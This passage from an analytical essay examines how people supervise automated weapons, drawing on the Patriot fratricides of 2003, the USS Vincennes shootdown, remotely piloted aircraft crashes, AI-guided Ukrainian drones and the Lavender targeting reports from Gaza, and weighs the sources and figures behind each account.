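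The inquiry found eight contributing factors. The Patriot's software identified anti-radiation missiles by criteria broad enough to cover those used worldwide, and a descending Tornado met them. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power, that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the unencrypted codes that all coalition aircraft used as a second means of identification, perhaps because it was cut off from headquarters. The Army had taught its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats, with little on the missiles Iraq had or on spotting false alarms. Planners had routed returning aircraft without considering where the Patriots were.

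The inquiry did not rank these factors, but it concluded that a reply from the transponder would have prevented the attack. Waiting would probably have prevented it too, because the software would have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. A better picture of the surrounding airspace would have made the Patriot crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. The most certain remedy was therefore in the Tornado, where no Patriot operator could see or repair the fault. The commander who reviewed the inquiry asked for a change to the machine, a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure, and an extra task for the people around it, a check with ground controllers after each take-off.

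Sources disagree about how long the crew had. The Ministry of Defence gives about a minute, while Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) gives less than ten seconds. They may be timing different things, such as the whole approach and its last stage. The inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries, so its figure is better for the whole approach. The difference affects the remedy, because a trained operator with a minute could question the label or radio the neighbouring battery, but with ten seconds he could do little more than accept or ignore the label.

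### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before any Patriot fired. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), units left their computers in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. The system could then select a target but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. This procedure, which needed no new equipment, helped cause a second accident ten days after the first.

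1. On 2 April, two F-18s were near Karbala in central Iraq, on their way back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. A Patriot battery reported an incoming ballistic missile, and the battalion's command centre marked the track as a missile.
2. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front also reported a missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery itself and the troops it was protecting.
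3. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the command centre, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He wanted to be prepared in case he had to fire.
4. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which the director either did not know or had forgotten. The system attacked as soon as a launcher became available.
5. The interceptor switched on its own seeker to find the missile, found the F-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

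Under the standby procedure, the ordinary order to make launchers ready became an order to fire. When launchers were already ready, only the automatic mode stood between a wrong label and a missile launch. Drill in the new procedure might have taught the director about the change. A message on his screen, warning that any launcher made ready would fire at the waiting track, might have been more reliable. But somebody would first have had to notice the problem, and the force had changed its procedure in the middle of a war.

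The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that, according to the official summary released by US Central Command, both batteries and the command centre had detected the jet and mistaken it for a missile. Hawley instead writes that there was no missile and that radar interference had created a false track, with the F-18 in the wrong place. His version deserves some weight because he had studied the classified inquiries and talked to the officer who led the Army's, although he published it 14 years later. It also avoids a problem the Post noted in the summary, which did not explain how anyone could mistake a jet for a much faster missile.

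In either version, the second report made everyone more confident, but if the same interference reached both radars, it added no evidence.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

US Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft in the war, so 18 percent of the engagements were fratricide. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the same 30 days, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary. Patriots therefore shot down roughly one friendly flight in 20,000.

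Both figures are correct, and the gap between them explains much of the crews' difficulty. There were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every Iraqi missile. At that ratio, even a very accurate classifier will produce many false alarms. The Army has not published how often Patriot mistook aircraft for missiles, so the error rates in this table are invented. The table's figures are based on the assumption that the system recognised all nine real missiles.

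| Invented rate of mistaking a friendly flight for a missile | False alarms | Real missiles | Share of missile alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 9 | 31% |
| 1 in 41,000 | 1 | 9 | 10% |

A manufacturer could fairly describe the system in the first row as 99.9 percent accurate on friendly aircraft, but an operator who believed its missile alarms would be wrong four times out of five.

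Exercises would not have revealed this. If a crew practised against 50 simulated missiles and 50 friendly aircraft, with the same error rate of 1 in 1,000, it would have to repeat the exercise about 20 times to see one false alarm. Until then, every alarm would be real, and the crew would be sensible to trust them all. The same level of trust would be far too high in Iraq, even though neither the machine nor the crew had changed.

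The problem was larger than the table suggests, because about 60 Patriot units were in the region and several might track the same aircraft. The Defense Science Board estimated that there were millions of possible sightings of friendly aircraft. It also reported that the encrypted challenge and reply had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had shown the will to fix it. It concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation, which suits heavy missile attacks, was a poor match for airspace full of friendly aircraft.

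### Where Hawley puts the causes

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot on and off since the late 1970s. In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked the laboratory to find out how the force had become prone to such accidents. Vane described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

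The main design fault that Hawley identifies in Patriot is that its automatic mode was mostly all or nothing, so a crew that switched it on had few points at which it could influence what the system did next. An engineer at the main contractor told him that the company had adapted the mode's logic from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once somebody authorized Safeguard to engage, its computer ran the battle. That was reasonable when almost anything arriving would be a warhead and the alternative was nuclear destruction, but Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly and tracks are often ambiguous.

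The causes in doctrine and training built up later. When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, its guidance told units not to use automatic mode. Crews used that mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War because such interceptions happen too fast for people to manage the details. Its apparent success led the Army to trust it, despite anecdotes of Patriot nearly shooting down friendly aircraft. By 2002, according to Kahn and colleagues, official guidance made automatic engagement the default.

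The Army gave its Patriot crews less training and staffed them with less experienced soldiers, some in key battery and battalion posts. The Army's board of inquiry complained that training consisted of "rote drills" and called Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers in the control vans had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had weakened. Bainbridge had predicted this loss of skill 20 years earlier for people who supervise automated plants.

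The false labels were a failure of both design and training. Hawley found that Patriot tests before the war had shown the software misclassifying tracks. The developers did not fully correct the problem, and the operators' courses did not cover it. Operators who did not know the labels could be wrong had little reason to check them. Everyone assumed that operators would catch the errors, but nobody tested whether they could.

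The Army had specialists whose job was to prevent this, but their reviews of Patriot over two decades dealt largely with controls, symbols and users' opinions, and missed the larger change from operating a weapon to supervising one. When tests revealed human errors, the people running the programme usually called them training problems that could be fixed later, and most were never fixed. The rules encouraged this, because after a failed test the manager responsible for the equipment had to produce a plan for repairing it, but the evaluators could not demand a similar plan from the command responsible for training. A fault called a "training issue" could therefore go uncorrected, just as the label "pilot error" had once kept faults from reaching the engineers.

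### The 1992 warning and what followed

Hawley had warned the Army in 1992, when he wrote a paper applying research on automation to air defence and told the people developing Patriot and its training to be cautious with automatic mode. His warning had no effect. After the shootdowns, a technical specialist from the Army's investigation told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

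The praise is a little generous. Hawley himself says his field is very good at predicting what kinds of error people will make with a machine, but very weak at predicting how many or when. The Army could have learned from the paper that its crews would trust the system too much, but not whether it would lose two aircraft or none. The tests that showed misclassified tracks gave it a second reason to act.

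The Army changed equipment, procedures and courses after 2003. The table combines Hawley's account with the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004).

| Problem in 2003 | Change | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Batteries lacked the wider air picture | Satellite radio for battalion command centres | Units still lost network connections in a 2006 test |
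| Software misclassified tracks | New software to identify and match tracks | Fratricides and near-fratricides were still frequent in that test |
| Two people in a van made the decision | More oversight from higher command, and a trial of a larger command post | The Air Force still had to authorise Patriot shots in 2017 |
| Crews learned to trust the label | Lessons on cases like those of 2003 and on questioning the system | Courses were not much longer in 2017, and crews still changed jobs too soon to become expert |

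The 2006 test is weaker evidence against the new software than it looks. Hawley watched the test unit prepare and saw it complete its training events without reaching the required standard. He points out that when soldiers are poorly prepared, nobody can tell whether a bad result comes from the equipment or the people. The test does show that the Army was again about to give a more complicated system to crews who could not use it. Ten years later, DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, was still warning that problems from an earlier Patriot test might persist in the next version, though it kept the details classified.

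Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, thought crews needed more than the obvious step of adding the 2003 accidents to the syllabus. The next error will probably look different, so crews also need practice with surprises they haven't been briefed on. The training must not teach them to distrust everything, because most alarms in a real missile attack will be correct.

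Hawley grew less hopeful over time. In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense* (2006), Hawley, Mares and Giammanco wrote that it was nearly impossible for people to compensate for a machine's unreliability, but they thought better design and training could manage the risk. By 2017, Hawley was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for someone supervising such a system, and he called reliable supervision "an unreasonable performance expectation" in many respects. He still wanted automatic mode for large missile attacks, which would overwhelm people.

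His doubt goes further than the Defense Science Board's advice to give operators more control. The Tornado shootdown supports his doubt, since the crew that fired had the final decision and made the wrong one. That crew lacked a second source of evidence, which a direct link to headquarters might have supplied.

Taking the decision to fire away from the crews also has a drawback. After the F-18 was shot down, the Air Force forbade Patriot crews to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to ask for permission. Hawley writes that the order in effect took Patriot out of the war, and that the coalition was lucky that Iraq fired no more missiles at it.

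### Aegis and the USS Vincennes

The US Navy has a similar weapon, Aegis, which tracks aircraft and missiles and can fire by itself. Kahn and colleagues compare the two to show how much depends on the organisation. The Army made automatic engagement its default, while the Navy preferred human decisions. Aegis crews can switch on separate automatic rules for challenging aircraft, identifying them and removing clutter from the screen, and can set the conditions for automatic firing. Several qualified sailors help to identify a track, even when the system could do it automatically.

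Human decision-making did not prevent the USS Vincennes from shooting down Iran Air Flight 655. On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 diving towards them, and the ship's missiles hit it seven minutes after takeoff, killing some 290 people.

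Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis had correctly identified a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off. The official inquiry, the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), confirms the climb but not the identification. The ship's data tapes show that Aegis recorded a steady climb and a Mode III transponder code, which airliners use. But military aircraft can also use Mode III, and Admiral William Crowe, then the most senior US officer, noted that nobody had ever claimed that Aegis could identify types of aircraft. Its data were accurate, but a person had to interpret them.

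The errors came from the crew and from the way the equipment presented the data.

- **The F-14 label.** A sailor checking transponder signals briefly saw a Mode II code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s, and announced an F-14. The Airbus was not sending it. The sailor had pointed the equipment at the airport, and it did not follow the moving aircraft unless he adjusted it by hand. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* states as fact that the signal came from an aircraft on the ground. The inquiry called this plausible but could not verify the source.
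- **The flight schedule.** A sailor looked for the flight in the timetable and missed it. The room was dark, the schedule involved two time zones, and the Airbus was 27 minutes late.
- **The dive.** As the aircraft came within about 15 miles, another sailor began reporting that it was losing height. His own console would have shown it climbing. The large screens that the captain was using could not show altitude as it changed.

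The captain's senior adviser on air threats passed on the report of a dive without looking at his console, which would have shown the climb. He testified that he had relied on people he knew and had no reason to doubt them. Kahn and colleagues treat the case as a bias against automation, but his testimony suggests that he trusted a shipmate's report and so never considered the console's reading, rather than considering it and rejecting it.

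The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the false reports of a dive mattered. General George Crist of Central Command thought the last report might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching, had not answered warnings and could have attacked from its true altitude. Both concluded that the captain had acted reasonably given what he knew. In the 1940s, pilots had misread altimeters by 1,000 feet even though the instruments worked as designed. Crowe similarly found that Aegis had worked as designed, but in the same memorandum he recommended improving its displays, for instance by showing on the large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

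The Navy then spent more than ten years studying how crews make such decisions. According to Hawley and Mares's summary of the results, good decisions depend on situation awareness, which depends on expertise that no display can replace. The Navy also concluded that ships should train whole teams together and prepare them for ambiguous situations. Team training addresses the worst failure aboard the Vincennes, in which each person took the previous person's mistake as evidence.

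The comparison does not prove that the Navy's approach is safer. Part of the evidence for the Navy's attitude is a 1991 training manual, which cannot show what the Vincennes crew had learned before 1988. Sailors following the same manual would assume that a contact was an enemy if it gave no correct reply and time was short, so a Navy crew might also have fired at the Tornado. Accident rates cannot be calculated from the three shootdowns either, because the two weapons faced different threats for different lengths of time. The cases do show that a person can pass on a false report as readily as a machine can.

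### Predator and Reaper crashes

Crashes of remotely piloted aircraft are more numerous, so researchers can look for patterns. In *Human Factors in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operations* (2006), Anthony Tvaryanas, William Thompson and Stefan Constable classified 221 mishaps from ten years of US military flying. Operator errors contributed to about 60 percent. In the Air Force, which flew the Predator, they linked these errors to the technological environment, a category that includes controls and displays. The reliability of this link depends on the original accident reports, because an investigator who never asked about the display would not have recorded a problem with it.

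In April 2006, a Predator B, which the Air Force calls the Reaper, crashed while patrolling the border near Nogales, Arizona, for US Customs and Border Protection. Its control station had two similar consoles, one for the pilot and one for the camera operator. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the pilot's console locked up and he transferred control to the other one. A lever there that had adjusted the camera's iris now controlled the engine's fuel. It was in the position that shut the fuel off, so the engine stopped.

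The checklist required pilots to match the levers before switching consoles, and this pilot had not followed it. The board cited that omission in its finding of probable cause. The pilot erred, but the design relied on him to remember the step just after his controls had failed. Chapanis's remedy for confused flap and wheel controls would also have applied here. A separate lever for the camera, or software that blocked the transfer of control until the levers matched, would have prevented the crash even if the pilot forgot the checklist.

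### When operators first see the software

*Machine Failing* (Jeffrey Ding, *Texas National Security Review*, 2024) traces some military accidents to how armed forces develop software. If developers finalize the requirements at the start and bring in operators only near the end, hazards that an operator would have noticed can remain when the system enters service. By then, correcting them is expensive, and the force asks its operators to work around them.

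Hawley describes the same process in Patriot and calls it an "irreversible waterfall". The Pentagon specifies a system in detail, builds it, tests it and issues it. Most of the serious testing comes just before a formal deadline, when little time or money is left to change anything. The overnight changes to the MV-75 cockpit illustrate the opposite approach.

The argument is convincing for faults that operators can see, such as the shared lever or a screen without altitude, but weaker for rare errors. A crew that tried an early Patriot for a week might never have seen it label a friendly aircraft as a missile, and Hawley warns that operators new to a system "don't know what they don't know". Early discovery is also not enough, because Patriot's tests had shown the misclassified tracks before the war and the Army went to war with the problem anyway. To test Ding's explanation properly, researchers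 would need to compare accident rates between programmes that involved operators early and those that involved them late, including programmes that had no accidents.

### Hindsight and the errors nobody counted

Investigators know the outcome, which makes the right choice look easier than it was. In the F-18 case, the Army board decided that the tactical director had enough evidence to abort the attack after launch, and it recommended a reprimand. Hawley calls this an obvious case of hindsight bias and doubts that the crew even knew it had fired at an aircraft.

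The same caution applies to Hawley's view that the accidents were "waiting to happen". After an accident, every earlier shortcut looks like a cause. Other units may have had the same rote drills, inexperienced officers and missing radios without shooting at anyone, but no inquiry examined them. The Defense Science Board acknowledged that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had failed.

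Near misses are seldom recorded. In June 1988, a month before the Vincennes shootdown, the frigate USS Halyburton repeatedly challenged a British Airways flight that was landing at Dubai. The pilot turned as the ship directed and nearly collided with another airliner. The US Department of Defense inquiry could include the incident because air traffic controllers in Dubai had formally protested. Patriot's close calls in the 1991 Gulf War are known only from anecdotes.

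Because of this gap, no one can judge how well the Patriot crews of 2003 caught the machine's errors. If 41 friendly flights appeared on their screens as missiles, as in the first row of the invented example, and crews held fire on 39 of them, they caught 95 percent of the errors. If only two flights appeared as missiles, they caught none. Investigators would have found the same two wrecks in either case. To tell the difference, the Army would have needed a record of every time a crew overruled the machine without incident.

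## What observation of recent wars shows

Crews in Ukraine meet every kind of failure often enough to count it, whereas investigators of the Patriot shootdowns had only a few wrecks to study. In *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army's research centre based on 38 interviews, Molloy reports that Ukrainian forces used more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025. But the crews, their ministry and the companies that sell the drones do most of the counting, and they count hits, which may include strikes that destroyed the wrong vehicle.

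### Training drone crews

The most common attack drone is a small quadcopter that explodes on its target. It is called a "first-person view" (FPV) drone because the pilot wears goggles showing the view from its nose camera. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025), a former Slovak officer, describes his six months in a Ukrainian FPV team in 2024 and 2025. He writes that the standard course took about five weeks and that becoming highly proficient could take months. Most of the pilots he met had skipped the course and learned on the job.

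Part of the difficulty lay in the drones themselves. Hobbyists had designed them for racing and aerobatics, so they were agile but unstable and could not really hover or fly slowly. Makers left out the compass and satellite navigation to save money, so pilots relied on their knowledge of the terrain and on directions from a navigator beside them. Ukraine had huge numbers of these cheap drones and expected its soldiers to make up for the machines' faults.

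Molloy reports that the armed forces once had no specialism for drone operators but have since created separate ones for particular types of drone, along with a separate service, the Unmanned Systems Forces. Radio Svoboda's *Сили безпілотних систем*, from June 2026, reports that this service accounts for 35 percent of hits on enemy targets and 2.5 percent of military personnel. This seems a strong argument for selecting and training specialists, although they may also get better drones and more promising targets.

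Researchers disagree about how much training a drone pilot still needs. In *Mapping the MilTech War*, a study for the French institute Ifri, Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues (2026) conclude that nobody can shorten the training cycle, and that courses should produce inventive teams instead of teaching one skill for life. They cite an instructor from a foundation that trains drone crews. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025 by the Washington think tank CSIS, draws much of its evidence from manufacturers and reports that soldiers can learn to use drones with automatic functions in 30 minutes to a day.

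Instructors and manufacturers each have a reason to answer as they did, but both can be right. An operator can learn to mark a target on a screen in half an hour, but needs longer to learn where to launch, how to hide an antenna and how to tell whose truck is on the road. One of Molloy's interviewees, whose brigade hunts Russian drones with interceptor drones, said success depended on pilots who could work with radar as well as fly.

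New models also arrive faster than instructors can rewrite a course. *Ukraine is fielding more drone-hunters than ever* (Mukhina, 2026) reported in August that a free simulator had added two interceptors so that operators could practise on each before receiving it.

### How often attack drones hit

The published success rates range from 10 to 80 percent, partly because they cover different crews and drones and partly because the people reporting them leave out different failures. The table includes data that the Birds of Magyar, a specialist drone unit, released about its own work, as reported by Asia Times.

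| What the figure covers | Date | Who supplied it | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most missions by cheap FPV drones | Published March 2025 | Front-line operators, to CSIS | 10–15% |
| Missions by highly skilled FPV pilots | Published March 2025 | Front-line operators, to CSIS | 30–50% |
| One team's FPV sorties | Six months in 2024–25 | Jajcay, from his own count | 43% |
| The same, including missions the team declined | Six months in 2024–25 | Jajcay, from his own count | 20–30% |
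| All sorties by the Birds of Magyar | March 2025 | The unit, in Asia Times | About 46 targets hit per 100 sorties |
| Drones with automatic final guidance | Published March 2025 | Interviews with officials, crews and makers by CSIS | 70–80% |

None of these is an independent audit. Jajcay's count is the most credible, because he had nothing to sell and reached a conclusion that his former comrades would not have welcomed, but it covers one team in one sector. *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with ‘Drones’*, a 2025 analysis from the British defence institute RUSI, is more pessimistic about the force as a whole. It concludes that in most cases only a small fraction of the drones Ukraine launches reach their targets.

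Jajcay's 43 percent hit rate also leaves out the quarter of all drones that had a fault and never took off. Most of his team's sorties were against targets that a mortar or another drone had already hit. He estimates that fewer than one sortie in ten achieved a precise strike that no other available weapon could have made. A commander who saw only the hit rate would not know that a cheaper mortar shell might have done the same job.

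### Flying under jamming and under attack

Russian jamming brought down 31 percent of Jajcay's sorties. Ukrainian jammers that nobody had warned the team about brought down another 3 percent, and interference from other drones at least 3 percent more. Some of these losses were command failures, because superiors occasionally insisted on a flight when Russian jammers were almost certainly working. A better rule about when to fly would have prevented those losses without any change to the drones or the pilots.

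Pilots found ways around the weak radio link. If hills or buildings were about to block the signal near the ground, a pilot could climb, point the drone at the target and let momentum carry it the rest of the way, though this made it much harder to hit a doorway or window. Teams sometimes waited half an hour for a free frequency. Manufacturers helped by making more frequencies available. According to Molloy, FPV drones used two main frequency bands in 2023, at 868 and 915 megahertz, but by 2025 they used frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, a wider range than the jammers along the front could cover.

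The most effective answer to jamming was the fibre-optic drone, which carries its signals through a thin glass cable that unrolls behind it, so there is no radio link to jam. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reported in September 2026 that such drones made up 70 percent of those used by Ukraine's National Guard, compared with about a fifth before. The pilot cannot circle a target or double back without tangling the cable, and has to fly slowly among trees to avoid snagging it. During the fighting in Russia's Kursk region, Ukrainian soldiers shot down slow-moving Russian fibre-optic drones with shotguns. Several pilots Jajcay spoke to resisted using the new type at all. Crews have since learned to combine the two types, sending a fibre-optic drone to destroy a jamming station and radio-controlled drones in behind it.

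Russian forces also systematically look for drone pilots, jammers and radars and strike them with artillery, glide bombs and drones, according to *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025), which draws on field research with Ukrainian units. They aim to push pilots back from the front, which shortens the pilots' reach. *Ukraine can't concentrate forces*, a 2026 Forces News report on later RUSI research, names the Rubicon Centre, an elite Russian formation, among the units that do this. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief says that one Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a single week. If that figure is even roughly right, a brigade can lose most of its operators in a week, and training replacements takes months.

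Crews responded by placing the antenna and the control station away from the pilot, and the pilot away from the commander, because anything that transmits attracts fire. Engineers then moved some pilots much further back. On the night of 24 March 2026, operators working remotely shot down Russian attack drones with interceptors, in what Molloy calls the first confirmed case. In April, the defence minister said that operators could now do this from hundreds or thousands of kilometres away. Working remotely protects people who are hard to replace, but it suits an interceptor guided by radar better than an FPV drone whose pilot needs to know the local hills.

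### From the crew to the factory

Ukrainian makers get much of their information directly from pilots. ZIR System, which sells a guidance module, asks new pilots what gave them trouble, changes the module in response, and works with drone schools to add it to their lessons. Design and training adjust to each other here, which rarely happened with Patriot.

Skydio, an American company, took longer. It had designed its older X2 drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, when planners had Iraq and Afghanistan in mind and expected little jamming. The X2 used fixed frequencies, and Russian jammers defeated it. According to CSIS, Skydio's staff made more than 30 visits to Ukraine between 2022 and 2024 and used what they learned in a new model that resists jamming and can navigate without satellites.

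Claims that designs change within weeks are true of prototypes and small modifications. Molloy gives four to six weeks for a major change to a long-range drone and less for an FPV. Equipping a whole force takes much longer, and for Ukraine's fibre-optic drones it took about two years. A Ukrainian company built one in 2022 and found that 500 metres of cable cost $1,000. In March 2024 a Ukrainian radio specialist documented Russian ones at the front, and Ukrainians copied them within a week. Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) still described Ukraine as trailing Russia in January 2026, although the outgoing defence minister said the armed forces had received 352,000 fibre-optic drones since the previous July.

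Ukraine also has a scheme that awards units points for confirmed hits and lets them exchange the points for drones. Makers whose drones hit more often should therefore sell more, so they can learn what crews prefer without anyone writing a report. But crews earn no points for calling off a doubtful strike, and a maker that improved the camera so that pilots could recognise civilians sooner would gain few extra sales.

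Software makers want recordings as well as opinions because they need images of real targets to train recognition programs. Livingstone reported in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (September 2026) that British companies had gained access to Ukrainian battlefield data through the Avengers AI Labs programme.

Rapid changes in equipment make pilots' work harder. Molloy interviewed a member of a brigade that uses 14 kinds of interceptor, and Jajcay's unit got its drones from many different workshops. Each model handles differently, and every change makes part of what a pilot has learned out of date. Molloy reports that the industry has begun to standardise partly for this reason.

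### What automatic guidance changes

The most important change to the drone itself is automatic terminal guidance, which takes over the last part of the flight. The pilot flies to the area, finds a target on the screen and marks it. Software then follows that patch of the image and steers the drone towards it, even if the radio link fails. Small Russian jammers typically protect the 200 to 300 metres around a vehicle or position. ZIR's module can lock on from a kilometre away, so the software can take over before the jammer cuts the link.

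One drone pilot told Reuters that without guidance he could never have hit what appeared to be a tank about 20 kilometres away, according to The Gaze's November 2025 article *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*.

The claimed rate of 70 to 80 percent can be roughly checked against Jajcay's figures. Of every 100 sorties, his team lost about 37 to jamming and interference and hit with 43 of the other 63. If guidance had prevented all 37 losses, and those drones had hit as often as the rest, the rate would have been 68 percent. Guidance should also prevent some pilots' misses, but it cannot stop warheads from failing to explode, which happened in about a tenth of sorties. So 70 to 80 percent is believable for drones that take off and find a target, but it would be too high for all the drones a unit receives.

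The rate also doesn't show how many crews had the equipment. In 2024, Ukraine ordered 10,000 AI-enhanced drones and built nearly 2 million drones in all. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that both armies were having trouble developing and using drones with machine learning. The newsletter Trench Art replied to Jajcay that guidance had spread widely in the months after his tour and had largely solved the jamming problem. By August 2026, a lessons analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment said that many of the country's drones could hold a target by themselves, according to Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*, a Bulgarian report of a Business Insider interview.

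Ukraine's Ministry of Defence announced in September 2026 that successful strikes using AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year (*Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones with AI guidance*). It gave no starting number, and hits could have risen tenfold just because crews flew ten times as many guided drones.

The trial the ministry was announcing is more informative. Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones* gives the rules. Each drone flew two kilometres, locked on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and had to hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Each of seven companies had up to three attempts and needed two hits. Six passed and were recommended for procurement, which is roughly the result we would expect if every design hit about 80 percent of the time. But three attempts are too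 few to tell good designs from mediocre ones, since a drone that hit only half the time would have an even chance of passing. The published rules mention no jamming, decoys or civilian traffic.

Guidance also reduces the value of flying skill. CSIS's figures show that without guidance, a highly skilled pilot succeeds two to five times as often as most crews. If nearly everyone succeeds 70 or 80 percent of the time with it, a ministry short of instructors will naturally buy guidance modules. Bainbridge's warning about fading skills applies to the pilots who must fly by hand when those modules fail.

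Guidance makes target recognition a more important skill, because the pilot has to use it earlier. A pilot steering by hand sees the target grow on the screen and can turn away in the last second, but one who locks on from a kilometre away has to decide from a smaller image. At 60 kilometres an hour the drone then takes a minute to arrive, and in that time a civilian car can pull up or a soldier can try to surrender. If jamming has cut the link, the operator who chose the target is out of the loop and nobody can call the drone off. Guidance can therefore make a drone much better at hitting the chosen target while making a wrong choice harder to correct.

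ZIR's program can distinguish infantry, tanks, trucks, minivans and civilian cars, but this does not make that choice any safer, because a vehicle's type does not show who is inside. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (September 2026) worried more about long flights, because a system error on a 200-kilometre mission could endanger civilians or friendly troops.

The percentage of a task that is automated is a poor measure of how much control the operator has. UNN's *Next-generation interceptors* reported in June 2026, citing the ministry, that a new interceptor automates 95 percent of the process of shooting down an attack drone. The operator still selects the target, and the safety of friendly aircraft depends on that choice.

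### Ground robots

In late 2025, armed Ukrainian ground robots held front-line positions for 45 days, according to The Cipher Brief. Ukrainian officials called it a first in modern warfare. Operators controlled the robots from safe places, watching through cameras and deciding when to fire. The robots needed reloading every 48 hours, or about 22 times. The achievement was keeping soldiers out of a trench where they might have died.

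In December 2024, Ukrainian forces successfully attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. CSIS points out that people operated the robots remotely, although some accounts read as though the machines had fought alone. Fourteen months later, Kostiuk and colleagues still called ground robots experimental. The robots carried supplies, evacuated the wounded and laid mines, but often failed near the front, where Russian drones could see them and radio links broke down.

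The use of ground robots has widened since. Ryan (2026), a retired Australian general, describes Operation Vivaldi, an offensive around the eastern town of Lyman that Ukraine made public in September. The 3rd Corps used ground robots for reconnaissance, obstacle breaching, mine clearing, resupply and evacuation, and as moving bombs. Heavy drones carried some of the robots to the flanks and rear of Russian positions. Infantry fought alongside the robots throughout. In April, Ukraine's president had ordered 50,000 ground robots for the armed forces.

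Ryan uses "autonomous", "semi-autonomous" and "remotely controlled" for machines across the war without saying how many ground robots belong in each group. Much of his detail about Vivaldi comes from videos that the 3rd Corps released. The videos are good evidence of what the robots were used for, but not of how often they broke down, got stuck or needed rescuing. CSIS found in 2025 that Ukrainian companies had hardly begun to put autonomous navigation into ground vehicles, so more robots may require more operators and do not necessarily mean more autonomy.

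Soldiers are asking for autonomy in defense against drones. Captain Oleksandr Yabchanka, who commands a battalion's robots, told Janes in February 2026 that he wanted a moving, autonomous system to shoot down FPV drones. A slow robot is an easy target, and its operator may have only seconds to see the drone coming.

### Targeting software in Gaza and Iran

Drone crews usually find their own targets or receive them a few at a time, but Israel's targeting software in Gaza produced them in large numbers. One system, the Gospel, recommended buildings as targets, and another, Lavender, flagged people as suspected militants.

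The best-known account of Lavender comes from the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for +972 Magazine in April 2024. They said the software flagged as many as 37,000 Palestinians. By their account, the army checked a sample of several hundred names, found about 90 percent correct, and then let officers act on the list without examining the evidence behind each name. One officer said he gave each target about 20 seconds, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

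The Israeli army denied the central claim. It said it used no AI system to identify militants, described the software as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said its rules required analysts to examine every target independently. The officers were anonymous, and the army had an interest in denying their account. Time-stamped logs of the reviews could settle much of the dispute, if the army kept them and let outsiders see them.

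If the officers were right, the check could not have caught most mistakes. Confirming that the target was a man would catch the error if a woman had the suspect's phone, but not if his brother had it. An error rate of 10 percent would mean about 3,700 people wrongly flagged. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could have approved the whole list in about five working weeks.

This may not have been automation bias. On Abraham's account, commanders knew the error rate and accepted it, and the officers who approved names in 20 seconds were following orders. Training them to be more sceptical would have changed little unless the orders changed too. Some writers have taken the reports from Gaza to show the opposite of the experiment with Israeli personnel, in which participants were warier of software than of human officers. But those participants, unlike the officers, could refuse a strike without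 explaining themselves to a commander.

Much less is clear about the 2026 war against Iran. Shereshevsky refers to reports that decision-support systems played a central part in US and Israeli operations there. He gives no number of recommendations, review times or error rates, so his account does not show whether American officers were able to judge what the software recommended.

### Whether approval survives only in name

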